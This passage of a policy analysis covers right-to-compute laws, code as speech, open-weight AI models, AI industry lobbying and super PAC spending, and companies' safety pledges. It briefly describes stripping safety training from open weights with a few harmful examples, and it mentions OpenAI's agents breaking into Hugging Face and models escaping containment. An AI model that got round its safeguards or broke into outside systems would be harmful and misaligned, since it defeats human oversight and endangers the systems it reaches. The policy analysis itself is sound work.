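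The words "lawful purposes" could undo much of the Act's protection. If Montana made very large training runs illegal, it could argue that nobody can carry one out for a lawful purpose. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would leave the Act with almost nothing to protect. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can override it. It also doesn't apply to federal law, so none of the bills in Congress would have to pass its test.

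None of the main American developers is based in Montana either, so the Act will probably matter more to data centres and cryptocurrency miners than to them. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already got a law passed in 2023 to protect Bitcoin miners.

Montana appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law, and no court is known to have applied it. ALEC included a model version in a policy toolkit for state legislators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). New Hampshire's bill reached the Senate but ended in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Some New Hampshire legislators also wanted to put the right in the state constitution, where a later legislature could not simply repeal it. In Ohio, a House committee approved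 an amended bill on 10 June 2026, but FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows no vote by the full House. South Carolina's bill went to committee.

The property claim is weakest for frontier AI. Governments already license people who handle explosives or dangerous germs, even on their own premises, because an accident would harm others. A training run that costs more than $100 million looks more like a chemical plant than a home computer, and a law can restrict such runs without restricting home computers.

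### Source code, weights and free speech

The free-speech claim relies on a case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program's source code, the instructions that a programmer writes. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one, in Bernstein v. United States.

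The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government was therefore licensing speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a judge. The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

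The ruling is famous, but its legal force is limited. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, but they also considered what the code does. In 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not the ideas in it.

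Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. People write and read source code, whereas training sets the weights automatically, and nobody can pick up an idea by reading trillions of numbers. Supporters of a right to publish reasonably reply that a digital photograph is also a long list of numbers that means nothing until software displays it, and that researchers do study weights to learn how a model works. But a model, unlike a photograph, could be used to break into a computer network. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it could uphold a restriction aimed at what the model can do, as long as the restriction served an important purpose and did not block much more speech than necessary.

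Bernstein may matter most for how officials run a licensing system. If weights count as speech and a developer wants to publish them, the approvals in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would need clear standards, a deadline and quick access to a judge. The free-speech claim is much weaker against limits on training or internal use, since those limits do not stop anyone from publishing an existing model.

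### "Little Tech"

Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the defender of small technology companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argued in "The Little Tech Agenda" (July 2024) that start-ups are essential to American innovation and that big companies use government to shut them out. The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not to regulate how models are developed. It also supports open weights, because a start-up that can download a good model does not have to pay to train one.

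The agenda's strongest point, beyond the fixed costs of compliance, is that nobody knows in advance which company will find a cheaper or safer way to build AI. If companies need permission to try, the public will never learn what those kept out would have made.

Some bills would clearly have this effect. California's AB 412 would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Masnick and Mullin report on Techdirt that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers compliance practically impossible because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. The group also objects that trying to comply would entrench the largest companies.

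The argument that regulation hurts start-ups is weaker against frontier safety bills, because their thresholds exclude nearly all start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in xAI, so its interests do not always match those of a small start-up.

Exemptions for small companies would not solve every problem for open weights. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the possibility that open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals. It offers no evidence about his motives, but the underlying problem is serious. If a law required every frontier developer to monitor its users, or to shut a model down on command, a company that publishes its weights could not comply, whatever its size or resources.

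### What open weights make possible

The most detailed recent attempt to weigh both sides comes from China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

Outsiders can examine an open model more closely than one they can use only over the internet. They can look for hidden flaws, check the developer's claims and study the model's internal workings, which some alignment research requires. The Indian Express reported that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face made a similar point after Amodei's September essay, saying that a handful of laboratories would not solve AI safety behind closed doors.

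Open weights also make people less dependent on the developer. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the export controls of June 2026, but nobody can cut off a model that a hospital or a foreign ministry has already downloaded. A month later, according to The American Conservative, Claude's safeguards against hacking kept Hugging Face from using it to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model, instead.

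Open-weight models can also compete with closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But a downloadable model can come with conditions. A company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and makes more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

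Supporters who care most about spreading power need more than published weights. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in September 2026 that a handful of entities must not control the frontier, and that both closed and open models should thrive. Weights let people use a model but do not give them the money, data or chips to build the next one, which the developer can keep to itself. Much of the sharing also depends on one platform, Hugging Face. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run these models, agreed in September to buy it for $12.9 billion.

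### Why developers cannot take weights back

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release. Once people have copies, the developer cannot block an abusive user or make anyone install a correction. A hospital can therefore keep using its model even if the developer wants to withdraw it, but so can a criminal.

Safeguards do not last well either. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge are often no better, and researchers have broken leading ones by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

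The size of frontier models offers some protection against people removing their safeguards, because retraining such a large model takes far more equipment and skill than running it. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, would need six of these computers, which a small business could afford. But the protection is limited, because one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

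Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. For models that fall between safe and unacceptable, they suggest a staged release. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

They also want developers to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is a sensible correction to alarm about every new model, but it can mislead when releases come quickly. If ten successive releases each made successful attacks 5 percent more common, the total increase would be 63 percent, though no single release would look important.

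The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is questionable for misaligned agents, because OpenAI can cut off one of its research models within seconds, but nobody could do that to thousands of copies on other people's machines.

### LeCun and Meta

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known advocate of openness. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and argues that a few companies should not control all of these assistants, just as they should not control the whole press. In 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of spreading fear that would lead to such control.

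LeCun also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so he sees little danger in publishing them. His argument about the press holds up even if he is wrong about this. His view of the danger has become harder to defend, because language models can do harm without human-level intelligence and can already carry out cyberattacks with little help.

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but the models had fallen behind the competition. In December 2025, Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* (2025) relayed reports, both of which proved correct, that Meta's next model might be closed and that LeCun would soon leave. Fortune's *Meta unveils Muse Spark* (2026) described the new model as even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only in a private preview.

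| Date | Meta model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters | Open |

Meta still releases open-weight models but now keeps its best models closed. Zuckerberg still wants American open models to be the best in the world, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), and he argues that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* contrasts the secrecy around Wonder with his suggestion on a podcast that competitors hiding their most powerful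 models could be dangerous.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, cites security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology. Holding a model back for some months does give a company time to see how people abuse it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others could modify it. But Meta's Wonder competes with ChatGPT and Claude, so the company would have had a commercial reason to keep it closed even if it were harmless.

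### How Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot publishes its best model and has tried to make it less dangerous first. British and American government institutes tested its previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On a simulated company network, K3 got through an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It was less dangerous than the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps, mainly because it was less capable at hacking.

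Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability itself in K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. The company found hacking material in two later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These were mid-training, when a model reads more specialised text after learning the basics of language, and reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept the general programming work.

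On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version without these measures solved 90.5 percent of the problems and the released version solved 81.0 percent, so the filtering doubled the share that the model failed. But the released version still outperformed K3, Moonshot's previous release, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, so anyone who downloads it gets a model that is better at hacking. Much of the skill needed for hacking comes with being good at programming, so a developer probably cannot remove the rest without making its product worse.

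Outsiders can repeat the test on the published model, which is an advantage of open weights, but they cannot check the 90.5 percent figure because Moonshot did not publish the unfiltered version.

Filtering training data should last longer than a trained refusal, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data from the start resist later tampering far better than models that developers patch afterwards. Moonshot's reported filtering came at later stages, so its model may be easier to retrain. A user can also supply the missing knowledge by giving the model a hacking manual.

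Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express. This limit rises whenever a competitor releases a closed model that is better at hacking. It is also looser than the standard Tse and colleagues propose, because it allows an open model that equals the best closed one. Such an open model is more dangerous than its closed equivalent because nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it.

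The Chinese government may soon set its own limit. The week before Moonshot's announcement, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find security flaws. The draft came too late to influence how Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, though the company may have anticipated it. If the final rules count publishing weights as an export, Moonshot will no longer be free to decide for itself how capable at hacking its released models can be.

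## Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and their investors try to shape the laws that would limit them by lobbying legislators and paying for election campaigns. A company's lobbying is harder to trace than its public statements, because federal lobbying reports list the bills it worked on and what it spent, but not which side it took. Most evidence about companies' positions therefore comes from letters, testimony and leaks.

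### Four fights over state law

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and wanted federal rules instead | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Lobbied against it | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | The Senate removed it |
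| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Newsom signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised an early version and supported the final one | Supported the final version | Governor Hochul signed it after weakening it |

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Musk supported it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. A year earlier Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, so critics accused the company of wanting regulation only in theory.

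Opposing one bill does not prove that accusation, because a company can want regulation and still think that a particular bill is badly written or that a state is the wrong body to pass it. A better test is whether the company gives its support once legislators fix the fault it complained about or take up the alternative it preferred. Anthropic objected that SB 1047 let the state punish developers before any harm had happened. Legislators changed this, and Anthropic then came close to endorsing the bill. OpenAI did less well on this test. In March 2025 it asked the White House to exempt developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would have left no binding rules at either level.

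The moratorium put Anthropic publicly at odds with the administration. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium, and that White House officials had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. A few days later, Amodei publicly called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. Andreessen Horowitz says it wants one national standard, but it supported the moratorium, which did not include one.

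Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Sacks called this regulatory capture. Amodei replied that the law covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups were exempt. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats against the bill's supporters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had said that OpenAI subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Encode was helping Musk in his lawsuit against the company. The subpoena is a matter of record, but the claim that OpenAI meant to frighten the bill's supporters is an inference.

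The RAISE Act shows how a company's position can differ from its president's. Jack Clark of Anthropic first worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt small companies. Hochul brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then supported it. By that time Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund, was trying to keep one of the bill's authors, Alex Bores, out of Congress. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) dates the group's choice of Bores as its first target to November 2025. Brockman had donated in September, so his gift shows that he was willing to fund a campaign against state regulation, but not that he wanted to punish Bores.

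Supporters of preemption tried again after the Senate vote. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the $42.5 billion in a broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The freeze had become permanent by the time Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2*.

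### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal AI bill in Congress. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which Anthropic's June position would allow only if the federal law was strong.

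Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act gave the regulator broad power to write rules, while Anthropic's draft gave it almost none, as Charlie Bullock pointed out in comments that appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft's emergency power was also narrower. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could have suspended one.

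Some parts were stronger. Developers would have had to employ auditors continuously, and the auditors would have had better access to information. A court could have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and developers would have had to report any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. But auditors would not have needed a government licence, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

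Calvin made the most serious charge, that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He read it as barring state courts from suspending a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Under his reading, only the federal government could seek a suspension. It would have to show that no lesser measure would work, and the judge would also weigh the harm to the developer. At the time, eight states were asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, a law like Anthropic's draft could have blocked such an order.

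Sacks, by contrast, argued that the draft's lower threshold for calling a system "frontier" could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic's June framework would have covered a developer of very large models only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the draft kept those conditions, it would have covered few start-ups.

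Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on 18 October in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include in the bill. He promised to narrow the preemption clauses and to work on stopping developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He also defended the court's role as a protection against abuse. Bullock had granted that someone who distrusts the executive branch might reasonably want that protection, and Anthropic had some reason for distrust after the Pentagon dispute and the June export order.

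Cimino also said that the draft's casualty and damage threshold for blocking a model came directly from California's SB 53. That is true but does not answer the objection. SB 53 uses the threshold to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, while the draft used it to decide when the government could block a model, a far more restrictive use.

Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed the leaked draft bill alongside Anthropic's loosened safety policy, its in-house chip team and its $500 billion in deals for computing power. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the commercial items were ordinary and offered his own list, which included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological misuse and its clash with the Pentagon. He added that a critic could find an ulterior motive for any of these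 decisions. His list is good evidence that Anthropic has acted on its positions even when that put it at a disadvantage, but it does little to defend the draft bill, which by Calvin's account would have overridden SB 53.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted Congress to pass preemption while Republicans still controlled it. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Cimino's account, in which congressional offices asked to see the June proposals as a bill. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal floor that states could exceed, so the criticism probably had some effect.

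### How a super PAC works

A candidate for Congress can accept only a few thousand dollars from each donor per election. A super PAC, a kind of political action committee, can accept any amount from a person or company and spend it on advertisements for or against candidates. It may not plan that spending with a candidate, and whoever files its reports certifies this under penalty of perjury on a Federal Election Commission (FEC) form. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) recounts how super PACs have grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in Citizens United v. FEC. The Center, which wants that decision overturned, counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's political groups before the 2026 elections.

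Money often passes through several committees. Leading the Future collects donations and passes them to Think Big, which supports or opposes Democrats, and to American Mission, which does the same for Republicans. Advertisements against Bores in New York carried Think Big's name, so a voter would have needed the filings to trace the money back to Marc Andreessen.

Donors can also go unnamed when their money passes through a nonprofit. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit does not, so when one gives to a super PAC, the filing shows only the nonprofit's name. Leading the Future has such an affiliate, Build American AI, and the rival network, Public First, has Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement on the safety side, where Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly known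 donor.

### Donors and totals

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million its super PACs disclosed, or 93 percent. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on election filings.

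NOTUS reported that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The lead committee's FEC filing for 15 August to 31 December shows $50.3 million. The network's total also included its affiliates, but even after most of another year its super PACs had disclosed only $80.8 million. At least $44 million of the announced sum must therefore have gone to the nonprofit, whose donors are secret, or have been pledges still unpaid when the tracker counted.

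Brockman dropped one such pledge, a second $25 million, in the autumn of 2026. He called the PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). OpenAI's employees had objected strongly to the campaign against Bores. A few weeks after dropping the pledge, he signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Supporting the PAC and signing the call do not strictly conflict, because someone can want federal limits and oppose state ones, but Leading the Future was not campaigning for the kind of limits OpenAI then proposed.

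Two former members of Congress founded Public First to counter Leading the Future, and it supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation (WYSU, 2026). In June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of that sum to Anthropic, which implies a second gift about as large as the first.

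Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on federal elections. This condition has a limited effect, because the nonprofit can use that money for policy work and spend more of its other donations on advertisements. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.2 million in staff donations, including $1 million from Amodei. In October, it showed that the network's super PACs had raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million. Late filings may explain the gap, but voters could not yet see where more than $10 million had come from.

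Meta put $65 million into four super PACs, mostly for state elections. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* links the money to Meta's worry about a patchwork of state laws. Two of the committees refunded $25 million in July and August. Meta described the refunds only as "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

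| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff | Meta |
| Federal campaign spending in the tracker | $37.3 million | $23.3 million by October | Not comparable, since most races were for state office |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | $40 million left after refunds, not all necessarily spent |
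| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 | None backed in the races described; its candidate for governor of California won |

The post-election totals and win counts for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. The totals are probably higher than the tracker's figures because they include state races and advertising by the nonprofits. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which federal filings would not cover.

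### What the money achieved

The most expensive fight was the June primary for New York's 12th District. The two networks spent $21.3 million there for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fortune (2026) put the total for the race at $27 million by including other safety groups. Leading the Future opposed Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, and he lost even though his supporters far outspent his opponents. But Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and told both sides he would not take cues from them.

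Leading the Future's record of 41 winners is less impressive than it looks, because a donor who supports candidates in safe seats will nearly always back winners. Sledge found that a week before the general election, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race failed when Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Two linked committees had spent $4.8 million on her.

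Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and so has an interest in the claim, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republicans lost in many places that November for reasons unrelated to AI, and Public First's own candidates lost seven of 17 races. Still, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. But the advertisements did not always give voters a chance to judge the donors' cause. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of Leading the Future's first ads, for a Texas candidate, mentioned "American technology investment" but not AI directly.

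A donation does not determine how a politician will vote. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, who has since promised to act on recommendations that include emergency shutdown powers. Public First spent almost $1 million on Representative Celeste Maloy, who later helped publish the outline of the SAFE AI Act. She had already worked on AI risk, however, so the group may have backed someone who already agreed with it.

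Opponents of regulation also need fewer senators on their side than supporters do. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators can therefore block one, so donors who want Congress to do nothing can succeed even if their candidates lose most of the contested races.

### The September campaign against safety groups

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that drew more than 173 million views. Within days, many accounts on X were calling safety advocates a "doomer cult", linking them to the "woke left" and attacking METR. The White House shared a Pentagon post that contrasted "Americanism" with effective altruism.

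Johnston (2026), who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that people tied to the AI industry drove much of this. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the story, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation. The active accounts included those of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

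The posts, their dates and many of the accounts' ties to industry are documented. Johnston infers that the accounts were coordinated, but his method cannot establish this. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the message, so their heavy posting is expected, and a widely discussed resignation could have prompted many critics to post at once without anyone organising them. He also found active accounts with no known industry ties, including some run by people on the left who regard talk of AI danger as company hype. Payments, shared drafts or private messages would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

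Journalists have found such evidence about an earlier effort. In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI had used outside vendors to place undisclosed advertisements with influencers on TikTok and Instagram, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a statement by The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the network. This makes a paid campaign in September more plausible, but it does not show whether there was one or who paid for it.

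The accounts responded to such suspicions by claiming that worry about AI is itself a paid campaign. This is partly true. Johnston concedes that safety groups have well-funded philanthropic support, and by its own count Public First spent more on the 2026 elections than Leading the Future's reported minimum. But money does not explain all of the concern. Coxon gave up a job at one of the richest AI companies to issue his warning, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason for concern regardless of who funds safety groups.

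## Pledges made to governments and how well they were kept

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have repeatedly promised governments that they would test their models, guard them and publish what they found. None of these promises carries a legal penalty. A company can also keep one without doing anything new, if it promised only what it was doing already. A pledge changed a company's practice if it meets four conditions:

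1. The pledge names an act specific enough to check.
2. The company performed the act after making the pledge.
3. The company would probably not have done so anyway.
4. Outsiders can verify that it happened.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a pledge, so the third condition always involves some judgement. A company that acts just before a deadline was probably responding to it. But the pledge is a less likely cause if customers were demanding the same thing or a law was about to require it.

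### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
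- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society;
- use AI on society's greatest problems.

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

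The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent there, with 11 companies at zero, while its detailed scores give 23 percent, with ten at zero. The figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in the abstract and full marks in the detailed scores.

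Google's score for red-teaming shows how the method works.

| Indicator | What the company promised | Google's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Its own staff attack the model | 1 |
| External red-teaming | Independent experts do so as well | 1 |
| Coverage of risks | The tests give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and harms to society | 0 |

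A score of 67 percent means two points out of three. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage, because their published tests addressed all five areas. A company that documented only four would have scored zero for coverage.

#### Why the scores can mislead

Public evidence can make a company look worse than it is. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. It may also have shared information privately with a government or a competitor. Some of the ten companies that scored zero for weight security may therefore have protected their models.

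Public evidence can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. Wang and colleagues gave points for describing a programme and could not check whether it worked. Marking AI-generated content earned the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Some promises were so broad that almost any effort would satisfy them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

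#### Whether the companies did anything new

A compliance score does not show whether the pledge caused the compliance, and the study did not compare signers with companies that had refused to sign. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better.

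Red-teaming clearly began earlier. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023, four months before the pledge.

The pledge to mark AI-generated content is more likely to have changed what companies did. In the first half of 2024, Google and OpenAI both joined the steering committee of the main industry standard, which attaches a record of origin to a file. But 2024 was also a year of major elections and widespread worry about deepfakes, and the EU was adopting a law that requires such marking. The pledge was probably one of several reasons they joined.

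Government testing is the strongest case. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. This was certainly new, since the institute had not existed when the companies made their pledge, and the agreements were announced publicly. But the pledge had asked companies only to "work toward" sharing information, and the creation of an institute with staff who could do the testing probably mattered more than the pledge. None of the other 14 companies that made the same pledge earned the point for sharing information with the government.

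### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI made a more precise public promise. Over the next four years, it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. A new Superalignment team would lead the work.

OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

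That summer Altman restated the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators that the company had always meant it that way. But the original announcement covered one problem, aligning superintelligence. "Safety work" could also include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to run the product.

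Even full compliance with the first version would eventually have taken only a small part of OpenAI's computing power, because the company promised a share of what it had in July 2023 and its supply has grown greatly since. If the supply tripled every year, for example, it would be 27 times as large by July 2026, and the promised amount would make up 0.7 percent of the total.

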